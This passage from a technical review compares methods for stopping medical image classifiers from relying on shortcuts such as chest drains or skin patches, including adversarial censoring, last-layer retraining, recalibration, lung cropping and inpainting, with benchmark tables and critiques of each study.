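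They also consider requiring a model's output to stay the same when only the attribute changes and everything else about the patient is held fixed. This avoids the need to match whole distributions. They argue that for sex or race, nobody can say exactly what should be held fixed, because sex affects organ size, tissue and the disease itself. The question is easier to answer for a text marker, which an editor can replace without changing anything about the patient.

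They accept that careful tuning of λ might avoid most of the harm from censoring. A moderate λ only discourages an encoder from representing the attribute more strongly than the diagnosis requires.

### Splitting the representation

Instead of deleting the attribute, a developer can give it a place of its own. The encoder produces two lists of numbers, z₁ for the diagnosis and z₂ for the attribute. Each has its own classifier, and a penalty D discourages the two lists from sharing information:

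minimize ½ · (L_y + L_a) + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

Here the attribute's error has a plus sign, because z₂ is supposed to predict it well. The diagnosis uses only z₁. The methods differ in how they measure dependence.

*Distance correlation* starts from the distances between every pair of patients in a batch of N, once in z₁ and once in z₂. After centring, these form two tables of numbers, A and B, and

dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Bᵢⱼ / N² )

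dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂) )

If patients who are close in z₁ also tend to be close in z₂, the products are mostly positive and the result is high. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure also detects curved relationships. In the full population, it is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent.

*MINE*, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains an additional network T on pairs of z₁ and z₂. Some pairs come from the same patient, and others combine two patients at random. If the lists are independent, nothing distinguishes the real pairs from the shuffled ones. The estimate comes from

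I(z₁; z₂) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp(T)]

where E stands for an average over pairs. The better T separates the pairs, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. This network needs many updates for every update of the encoder, which makes MINE slow.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two sets of points. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, which gives about zero if both sets have the same distribution. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues used it in *AutoTransfer* to compare the representations of different people, which directly tests whether z depends on the person. Müller and Berens, whose benchmark follows, instead compared the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂. However, z₁ and z₂ can have the same distribution without being independent. For example, if z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, this penalty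 would be about zero.

### A benchmark on three datasets

Müller and Berens compared ordinary training, rebalancing, adversarial censoring and the three split methods, each with and without rebalancing. They used three tasks:

- telling the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, where the attribute was thin or thick writing
- detecting pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays, where the attribute was the patient's sex
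- detecting drusen, deposits under the retina, on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, where the attribute was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail from the image

In each training set, label and attribute agreed in 95% of cases, and both classes were about equally common. The models were tested on the dataset's original test images, a balanced set in which label and attribute were uncorrelated, and an inverted set in which they disagreed in 95% of cases. The original OCT images had no filter. The cells give the AUROC on the original, balanced and inverted sets, in that order, averaged over five training runs.

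| Method | Digits | CheXpert | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Censoring | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Censoring + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.88 |
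| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |

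Censoring clearly beat ordinary training on all three inverted sets, but on the X-rays it recovered less than half of what rebalancing did. Adding censoring to rebalancing lowered the inverted score on the X-rays from 0.84 to 0.72. The adversarial training itself is a more likely cause of this drop than the loss of information about patients' sex. A network may need that information to read an X-ray properly, but its loss can't be the whole explanation, because distance correlation with rebalancing removed more of it from z₁ and still scored 0.85.

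Distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays until the researchers combined it with rebalancing, as expected from the conflict argument. When effusion and sex agree in 95% of cases, z₁ and z₂ can't both be accurate and independent. The same argument should apply to MINE, but MINE did equally well without rebalancing, and the benchmark doesn't explain why.

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a split representation. Their evidence that this beats rebalancing alone comes mainly from the OCT scans, where the inverted score rose from 0.90 to 0.98. The X-rays were the only task with a natural medical attribute, and there the scores of 0.84 and 0.85 differed by much less than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04). The X-ray results are therefore no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

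Rebalancing also converged fastest on the X-rays, taking 2 minutes, compared with 6 for ordinary training, 19 for censoring, 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing and 52 for MINE. On the digits, MINE took more than eight hours and ordinary training about a minute.

The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation in the training data. On the digits, no method helped much until label and attribute agreed in more than 85% of cases. At 98%, the best methods raised the inverted AUROC by 0.25 to 0.30. Gains on the OCT scans began at around 90% agreement and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Censoring without rebalancing got worse there once agreement exceeded 90%, but censoring with rebalancing stayed stable up to 98%. This also fits the conflict argument, since the penalty for full invariance grows with the correlation.

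The study's design limits how far these results apply. Each dataset had a single attribute with two values, which the researchers knew in advance and had labelled for every image. The encoders compressed each image into four numbers, two for each half of a split representation. A normal network uses hundreds or thousands, so it has many more places to encode an attribute. The researchers also trained the medical encoders from scratch, and the ranking may differ for pretrained ones. Most hospital data contain weaker correlations than 95%, although the COVID-19 collections contain stronger ones.

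Unlike rebalancing, censoring does not require dividing cases into groups, a practical advantage that the benchmark could not show. An adversary can predict a continuous attribute such as age, or one with dozens of values such as a person's identity. To rebalance by age, researchers would have to divide the cases into age bands and find enough patients for each.

### What a fresh classifier can still recover

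A representation can still encode an attribute after the adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance. Elazar and Goldberg showed this for text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They censored demographic information about the writers until the adversary did no better than chance. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's representations still recovered the attributes substantially better than chance.

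The encoder can lower H(a) − L_a without removing the attribute. This difference equals the mutual information only for the best possible adversary. For any weaker one it is lower, so the encoder can reduce it by storing the attribute in a form that adversary can't detect. Suppose z is a single number, equal to 0 for every patient without a drain and to +1 or −1, equally often, for patients with one. A linear adversary's score can only move in one direction as z increases, so its cross-entropy is lowest when it assigns every patient the same probability of having a drain. A network that can square z can identify every patient with a drain. *AutoTransfer* therefore recommends a strong adversary, trained until it stops improving. Even then, the adversary has to keep adjusting as the encoder changes during training, whereas a classifier trained afterwards works with a fixed encoder.

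Müller and Berens tested for such remnants by predicting each patient's attribute from the majority among the 30 nearest patients in the representation. On the balanced test set, an accuracy of 50% would mean that nothing was left. For the split methods, the figures apply to z₁.

| Method | Writing style (digits) | Sex (CheXpert) | Filter (OCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
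| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Censoring | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Censoring + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

After censoring, the vote still identified the patient's sex 69% of the time. The benchmark does not report how well the adversary could still predict sex, so censoring may have hidden sex from the adversary but not from the vote, or it may have been too weak. MMD with rebalancing seems to have run into the copying problem described above on the OCT scans. Both halves of the representation predicted the filter 96% of the time, and they predicted drusen almost equally well, at 85% and 80%.

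Information about the artefact that remains in the representation need not harm the diagnosis. Writing style was still recoverable 84% of the time after rebalancing and 98% of the time after MMD with rebalancing, yet both methods reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the inverted digits. Their last layers made little use of the style information that the encoder had kept. This information becomes a risk if somebody later uses biased data to fit a new last layer to the same encoder. Developers who retrain only the last layer do the opposite of censoring and leave the attribute in the encoder on purpose.

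The choice of test affects how successful censoring appears. When Bethge and colleagues censored the source of their EEG recordings, the adversary did no better than chance. They also fitted a new, simple classifier after each round of training, and this showed only that leakage declined under the stricter settings. A more flexible classifier might have detected more leakage. Developers who want to claim that an attribute has been removed should therefore test the frozen representation with several kinds of classifier, using cases that played no part in the censoring.

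Better estimates of the remaining information may also improve the training itself. *Improving Subject Transfer in EEG Classification with Divergence Estimation* (Smedemark-Margulies, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual adversary with two alternatives in more than 60,000 training runs. A penalty based on a different estimate of mutual information gave significantly higher accuracy on new people when each method had its best settings. A penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another, was less sensitive to the settings. Lower sensitivity is especially useful for λ, because developers usually lack the misaligned cases needed to tune it.

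## Last-layer retraining and recalibration

Last-layer retraining and recalibration leave the encoder unchanged, whereas censoring is meant to remove the artefact from it. The assumption is that the encoder has already learned features of the disease through ordinary training, and that the last layer merely gives the artefact too much weight. If one number in the representation indicates a chest drain and another a collapsed lung, a developer with a small amount of suitable data can reweight them in minutes.

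### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their method *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data. This step needs no attribute labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out cases whose label and attribute are both known. Keep every case from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
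4. Fit a new last layer to the representations of these m cases by logistic regression, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

The fourth step solves

minimize (1/m) · Σ ℓ(σ(w·zᵢ + b), yᵢ) + α · Σ |wⱼ|

In the balanced set, pneumothorax is equally common with and without a drain, so the best weight for a number that records only the drain is zero. The penalty matters because the representation often has more numbers (2,048 for ResNet-50, a standard image network) than there are balanced cases. It pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to exactly zero, and its strength, α, is the only setting to tune.

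Refitting on the original training cases works less well, probably because the model has memorized them, which makes the representations of misaligned cases easier to classify than those of new patients. Kirichenko and colleagues also advise cutting the groups to equal size rather than sampling rare cases repeatedly.

The method needs far fewer attribute labels than rebalancing the whole training set, but the smallest group still limits the size of the balanced set. If the 200 held-out X-rays from the invented archive included only two of drained patients without a pneumothorax, the balanced set would have eight images, two from each of the four groups.

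### Does the encoder really know the disease?

The first evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions that differed in how often the background matched the type of bird, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

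| Background matched the bird in | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of training images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognized the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the misleading background was removed.

However, all these encoders had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted only the last layer of such an encoder, without training the encoder itself on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the encoder was also trained on Waterbirds. Most of the encoder's useful features for recognising birds therefore came from ImageNet,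 so the Waterbirds results give no reason to expect that an encoder trained on biased X-rays will learn useful features of the lungs.

In a second experiment, Kirichenko's team trained networks from random weights. Like Shah and colleagues, they stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a second picture, which showed another digit, a garment or a vehicle. The label depended on the lower picture, but in one version the upper digit always matched the label. The networks then relied entirely on the upper digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer, fitted to balanced data, could still classify the lower picture well if it showed a digit or a garment, but could classify vehicles well only if the upper digit had not matched the label in at least 1% of the training images.

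This qualifies the earlier finding that networks learn only the simple feature, because the encoder retained information about the lower picture even though the output did not depend on it. A control experiment makes the result less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an encoder only on the upper digits, then fitted a new last layer to the full images. The resulting model reached 92.5% for the lower digits, 92.1% for the garments and 61.4% for the vehicles. An encoder trained to recognize one kind of simple shape is evidently useful for others, so a high score on the digits or garments is possible without learning the lower picture during biased training.

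How easy the shortcut is compared with the intended feature also matters. *Beyond Distribution Shift* measures difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before a vote among similar images settles on its final answer. The average was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for garments and 6.8 for everyday photographs. When a photograph was the shortcut and a garment the intended feature, networks classified the garments with 99% accuracy after the photograph had been blanked out. With a digit as the shortcut, accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, although both shortcuts had predicted the training labels perfectly. A shortcut that is harder to learn than the disease may therefore do little harm. (Blanking is an imperfect test. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network may take an empty square for a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.)

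### Results on the standard benchmarks

DFR did well on two image and two text benchmarks. In one text benchmark, MultiNLI, the model classifies how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is negation words. In the other, CivilComments, the model classifies whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. *Group DRO*, the strongest established method, gives extra weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest error, so it needs the attribute for every training case.

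| Benchmark | Ordinary training, worst group / average | DFR, worst group / average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% |

The balanced sets were small, with 532 images per draw for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA, because the rarest held-out groups had only 133 and 182 images. The comparison with group DRO slightly favours DFR, because DFR fits weights to held-out data that group DRO uses only to choose settings. Average accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, as expected when a model stops using a cue that helps in most cases.

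Izmailov and colleagues then applied DFR to networks trained with methods such as group DRO, to test whether those methods produce a better encoder than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, DFR raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1%, while the accuracy of a network trained with group DRO went from 90.7% to 89.9%. On all the datasets they tried, no method's encoder beat the ordinary one by more than 1 to 2 percentage points after refitting, which suggests that the methods' gains had come mostly from a better last layer.

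The choice of encoder made a larger difference, since DFR can only reweight the features the encoder supplies. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. Pretraining also helped. On MultiNLI, a pretrained language model reached 73.8% in the worst group after refitting, compared with only 45.4% for one that started from random weights.

Kirichenko's team found the same limit with texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict, and the standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on images without informative texture raised the share to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

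### Chest X-rays with a missing group

Izmailov and colleagues also tried refitting on the NIH's chest X-rays, with pneumothorax as the label and the drain as the shortcut attribute. They calculated one AUROC for drained and one for undrained pneumothoraces, each against the patients without a pneumothorax, and reported the lower of the two. Refitting raised this lower AUROC from 0.688 to 0.716, or from 0.713 to 0.725 when the original network had been trained with equal weight on both classes.

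These small gains are weak evidence about DFR, because Izmailov and colleagues could not carry out its central step, balancing the groups. The held-out data contained 300 drained and 204 undrained pneumothoraces, and 10,714 images without a pneumothorax, in which nobody had labelled the drains. The researchers could not identify any patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so they had three groups instead of four. They refitted the last layer on all the held-out images without balancing them. In those data a drain still indicates pneumothorax, so there was no reason for refitting to reduce the weight given to drains.

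One argument is that a model need not ignore a chest drain if every patient with one has a pneumothorax, as long as the model also does well on patients without drains. But hospitals do have patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, because drains are also used to remove fluid. The labels identified no such patients, though the images may have included some.

### Coloured patches on skin photographs

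A missing group was also the main obstacle in a study of skin lesions. Many photographs of harmless lesions in the ISIC archive show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, retrieved 17,881 benign images, 8,349 of them with a patch, and 2,513 malignant images, none with a patch. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images, 60 for refitting and 479 for testing. The balanced set had 60 images per group. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

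| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

DFR found many more of the cancers but raised the false-positive rate on unpatched benign lesions from about 6% to 22%. That trade-off may be good for a screening tool, but it is weak evidence that the model stopped using a shortcut, because lowering the cut-off for calling a lesion malignant would have had the same kind of effect. Only about 20% of the unpatched training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, so refitting on the balanced set multiplies the prior odds of cancer for an unpatched lesion by about four. The mean of the accuracies on benign and malignant unpatched lesions, which a simple shift of the cut-off tends to change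 less, rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

The second row is also odd. If the ordinary network had treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, pasting one onto a cancer should have made it miss more cancers, but it found 65.0% of cancers with a pasted patch and 64.4% without. After refitting, cancers with a pasted patch became the easiest group to classify correctly, even though real patches were still associated with correct benign predictions. One explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones. Every pasted patch in the balanced set was on a cancer, so the refitted network may have learned a new shortcut, treating a pasted patch as a sign of cancer. Le and colleagues did not test this, though they could have done so by pasting patches onto benign lesions as well.

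### Units that respond to both lesion and patch

Le and colleagues had another reason to doubt that DFR had removed the shortcut. They mapped which parts of the image activated each number in the representation, often called a *unit*, and described three types. Some units responded to the patch, the surrounding skin or the edge of the image, and DFR gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion, even when a patch was present. The third type responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these.

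Changing the weight cannot repair a unit of the third type. For example, a unit might activate strongly for both irregular lesions and any patch. A positive weight makes the model call irregular lesions malignant, but it also raises the score of every patched image. A weight of zero removes both effects. A patch-only unit with a negative weight could cancel the extra score, but other units would have to supply the information about the lesion, because the mixed unit no longer carries it once a patch appears.

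DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues think this shows that DFR discarded many irrelevant features. The penalty and the small sample may also be responsible, since 240 images are enough to estimate only a few of the 2,048 weights. DFR may therefore have dropped useful features along with useless ones.

The evidence for the three types consists of selected examples. Activation maps can mislead, as the experiments with planted hospital tags showed, and Le and colleagues say their maps may not be accurate enough. Le and colleagues also do not determine whether logistic regression selected the wrong units or the encoder never learned to represent the lesion separately from the patch.

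### Using features from every layer

An earlier layer may still keep lesion and patch apart even if the last representation mixes them. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted a linear classifier to the features from all layers of a trained network. They used balanced data and a penalty that removes whole features, kept the features with the largest weights, and fitted the final classifier to those. The table gives the worst-group accuracy over five runs, including runs on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images.

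| Dataset | DFR | All-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |

The gain on the skin images is no larger than the variation between runs, and the mean accuracy over the groups rose only from 78.1% to 78.2%. Most of the selected features came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong shortcut features there. On these results, the extra stage offers developers little benefit and adds several settings to tune.

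### Recalibrating each group

Kina and Petersen change even less of the model. They leave the last layer alone too and correct its scores after training. If ordinary training has built the prevalence of each drain group into the scores, as the earlier calculation with prior odds suggests, one can take it out again. Let r be the model's score for a patient in drain group g, π_g the prevalence in that group's training data, and π* a reference prevalence for both groups. *Prevalence-equalized recalibration* replaces r with

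r* = (π*/π_g) · r / [ (π*/π_g) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) · (1 − r) ]

In terms of odds, this divides by the group's prior odds and multiplies by the reference odds:

new odds = old odds × [π*/(1 − π*)] / [π_g/(1 − π_g)]

In the running example, 75% of drained and 25% of undrained patients have a pneumothorax. With a reference prevalence of 50%, the formula divides a drained patient's odds by 3 and multiplies an undrained patient's by 3. The four scores from the earlier table change as follows:

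| | Lung 3 to 1 against disease | Lung 3 to 1 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.90 → 0.75 |
| No drain | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.50 → 0.75 |

Of the two patients who both scored 0.5, the one with a healthy-looking lung and a drain now scores 0.25, and the one with a diseased-looking lung and no drain scores 0.75. Each score now depends only on the lung. A different reference prevalence would change all the scores but not their order, so it would not affect the AUROC.

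A real network may not follow the optimal rule exactly, so Kina and Petersen fit the correction to validation data. They use *beta calibration*, which has three adjustable numbers, u, v and c, for each drain group:

new log-odds = u · ln r − v · ln(1 − r) + c

When u = v = 1, c is the only correction, and the formula above corresponds to c = −ln 3 for drained patients and c = +ln 3 for undrained ones. Within each group, the validation cases are weighted so that diseased and healthy patients count equally.

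They also propose a version that works during training. It adds a penalty on the difference between the average scores of drained and undrained patients, calculated separately for those with and without a pneumothorax:

L = L_y + λ · ½ · (spread among the diseased + spread among the healthy)

where each spread is the standard deviation of the two groups' average scores. This resembles conditional censoring, but it acts on the score and leaves the representation alone. It therefore also works with a frozen foundation model.

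### The CheXpert experiment

Kina and Petersen tested these methods on their drain-biased CheXpert data. They used 2,307 images for training, 577 for validation and 100 for testing, with the test images split equally among the four groups. The table gives the AUROC on aligned cases, then on misaligned cases. "Score matching" is the training penalty, with the averages calculated over the whole training set.

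| Encoder and method | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ordinary training | 0.995 / 0.226 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, DFR | 0.806 / 0.452 | 0.720 / 0.590 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen), ordinary | 0.878 / 0.577 | 0.692 / 0.848 |
| MedSigLIP, DFR | 0.731 / 0.630 | 0.767 / 0.610 |
| MedSigLIP, score matching | 0.681 / 0.857 | 0.577 / 0.912 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen), ordinary | 0.899 / 0.640 | 0.731 / 0.895 |
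| MedImageInsight, DFR | 0.747 / 0.689 | 0.758 / 0.686 |
| MedImageInsight, score matching | 0.773 / 0.890 | 0.683 / 0.943 |

In the first row, a network that seemed to have learned to detect little except the drain reached 0.73 on both kinds of case after a correction with six adjustable numbers. Kina and Petersen conclude that the representation still contained the disease features and that the classification layers were the main problem.

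The numbers fit the prior-odds explanation well. The optimal rule in the earlier calculation produced almost the same two AUROCs as the DenseNet. Removing its prior odds would bring both to 0.77, the AUROC of its lung evidence alone. If the network's scores had contained information only about the drain, recalibration would have left both of its AUROCs at 0.5. The remaining information may not all come from the lung, however, because recalibrating for drains does not remove other shortcuts, such as the marks of a portable machine.

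On a second dataset, from a pneumothorax competition run by the imaging society SIIM and the American College of Radiology, the ordinary DenseNet scored 0.991 on aligned cases and 0.496 on misaligned cases. Kina and Petersen report that recalibrating it again gave the best result of the methods they compared.

### What recalibration cannot improve

Both AUROCs in the experiment compare drained patients with undrained ones. In the aligned AUROC, the drained patients have a pneumothorax and the undrained patients don't, while in the misaligned AUROC the reverse is true. Recalibration shifts the predictions for one group relative to the other, so it can change both AUROCs a great deal.

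Recalibration never reverses the order of two patients who both have a drain or both lack one, so the AUROC among undrained patients stays the same. In an emergency department, where hardly any patients have a drain yet, it would barely change a detector's ranking.

Recalibration can still help there by changing which patients the model flags. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, an undrained patient with a diseased-looking lung is missed with a score of 0.5 before recalibration, but flagged with a score of 0.75 afterwards. Lowering the cut-off for undrained patients would have the same effect, including the additional false alarms. If doctors are to read the score as a probability, the developer also has to set the reference prevalence to that of the clinic, because a score calibrated to a prevalence of 50% greatly overstates the risk where 5% of patients have the disease.

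DFR, in contrast, could improve the ranking of undrained patients, because it changes the relative weights of all the features. The two AUROCs can't show whether it did, because neither compares undrained patients with each other. A separate AUROC for each drain group would show this directly.

### How strong the comparison is

With 100 test images, each AUROC is calculated from 25 patients with a pneumothorax and 25 without. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.87. The differences Kina and Petersen report over ten training runs do not capture this uncertainty if every run used the same test images. The improvement from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be due to sampling error, but many of the smaller differences between methods could be.

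After recalibration, the foundation models' misaligned scores exceeded their aligned scores by about 0.16. The two should have been about equal, so the correction seems to have gone too far and now favours undrained patients. The small test set may explain part of the gap, although the DenseNet showed no gap on the same test set. The correction may also have fitted the 577 validation images better than it fitted new ones. Applying it after score matching widened an existing gap, and Kina and Petersen leave the explanation to future work.

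The experiment is also a hard test for DFR, because DFR has to fit a weight for every input to the last layer using only a balanced part of the validation data, while recalibration fits three numbers per group. On the DenseNet, the standard deviation of DFR's scores between runs was more than 0.12, which suggests that it had too few cases. Kina and Petersen's suggestion that last-layer retraining is unnecessary may not hold for a hospital with thousands of labelled images.

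Recalibration needs the attribute for every future patient, while DFR needs it only for the held-out cases. This is because the recalibration formula depends on whether the patient has a drain. A hospital usually knows which scanner it used, but a person or a program has to record each drain. Suppose an automatic detector misses the drain of the patient with a healthy-looking lung and an original score of 0.5. The formula then raises the score to 0.75 instead of lowering it to 0.25, which makes the odds nine times too high.

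The CheXpert results probably understate this difficulty, because Kina and Petersen discarded the X-rays with uncertain drain labels, and a clinic has to assess patients even when the drain is hard to see.

Both remedies, like rebalancing, fail when a group is empty, as in the COVID-19 collections with one source for each diagnosis. DFR has no cases to draw from that group, and the recalibration formula divides by zero because the prevalence in one attribute group is 0% or 100%.

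## Changing the input or telling the model where to look

A developer can erase an artefact from the images even when a group is empty, for example when no photograph of a cancer has a coloured patch beside it. But the developer has to know where the artefact is in the image, or at least what it looks like.

### Cropping to the lungs

Many artefacts in chest X-rays, such as text markers, lie near the edge of the image. Developers therefore often train a second network to outline the lungs, then crop the image to that outline or black out everything outside it. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a region drawn around the lungs and heart with a small margin contained on average 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal in three datasets, so cropping to it would lose little. Tight outlines are riskier, and *MedSAM-based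 lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that they lowered performance. The best average AUROC, 0.794, came from unmasked images. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the masks may have removed shortcuts, useful signs of disease, or both.

External tests are more informative, but their results so far are not encouraging. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten detectors on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres and tested them on patients from Leeds and Granada. Retraining the best three on X-rays cropped to the lungs did not improve performance. Cropping can only help a model that relied on cues outside the lungs, and data from so many centres may have contained few of them. In *Development of Debiasing Technique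 for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, segmenting the lungs alone made results worse on both internal and external images, while suppressing the ribs gave the best external results.

A model can still tell where an X-ray came from when it sees only the lungs. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) reports that segmentation made the source databases harder to tell apart, but a network still recognized one of them with an F1 score of 0.91. That database predates the pandemic, so recognizing it is enough to rule out COVID-19. The study also tested whether a model trained on COVID-19 images from one database could recognize the disease in others, with an AUROC of 0.9 in the published version. This is better evidence that the model learned something about the disease, although a model could also score well by recognizing the source of the negative images.

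Scanner noise shows why a mask does not hide the source. Suppose that two scanners differ by 5% in the strength of their noise. An estimate of noise strength from N independent pixels has a relative error of about

1 / √(2N)

For 10,000 lung pixels, a fifth of a small 224 by 224 image, the error is 0.7%, so the 5% difference is easy to detect. A network would need more pixels in practice, because noise in real images is correlated between pixels and the anatomy obscures the difference. Contrast between lung and rib also depends on the machine and its software. The lung outline carries information too, because lungs look different in a patient who is lying in bed and cannot take a deep breath. A segmentation network may also outline diseased lungs less accurately than healthy ones, which would add a new artefact. Harkness and colleagues took precautions against this.

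*Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) found lower accuracy on segmented COVID-19 images but still recommends segmentation, because without it nobody can be sure that the model uses the lungs. It also acknowledges that the type of machine or the patients' age may explain the model's correct answers.

### Painting over the artefact

*Inpainting* replaces part of an image with pixels that a network generates to fit the surroundings. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used inpainting to remove the coloured patches from benign ISIC photographs. They trained the network to fill random ellipses near the edges of photographs without patches, so that it learned to generate only skin. They also enlarged the area to be filled, because a few leftover coloured pixels could have made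 the network paint the patch back in.

They trained one classifier on the original photographs and another after painting over every patch. The table shows the share of test images that each classified correctly.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted over | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
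| Malignant, unaltered | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The original classifier missed most cancers when there was a patch beside them. Retraining reduced the harm but did not remove it. Painting skin over the same spot had little effect, so Nauta and colleagues concluded that the patches were not covering anything important. They suspect that the retrained classifier reacts unpredictably to patches because its training images contained none. If so, a clinic would have to paint over the patches in new photographs too.

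The retrained classifier also correctly classified 99.3% of benign photographs that had once had a patch, but only 58.6% of those that never had one. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patched photographs may simply show more obviously harmless lesions. The classifier may instead have learned to treat painted skin as a sign of a benign lesion, since every painted training image was benign. The researchers see little evidence of this, but their own check gives some reason for concern. When they painted over a random area of photographs without patches, the share of cancers found fell by 7.5 percentage points for the retrained classifier and by 3.2 for the original one. They sensibly propose including randomly painted images in training if this happens.

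### Evening out or randomizing the appearance

Inpainting can't remove the look of a scanner, because it covers the whole image. *Harmonization* tries to make images from different machines look alike. The simplest version subtracts an image's average brightness m from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s

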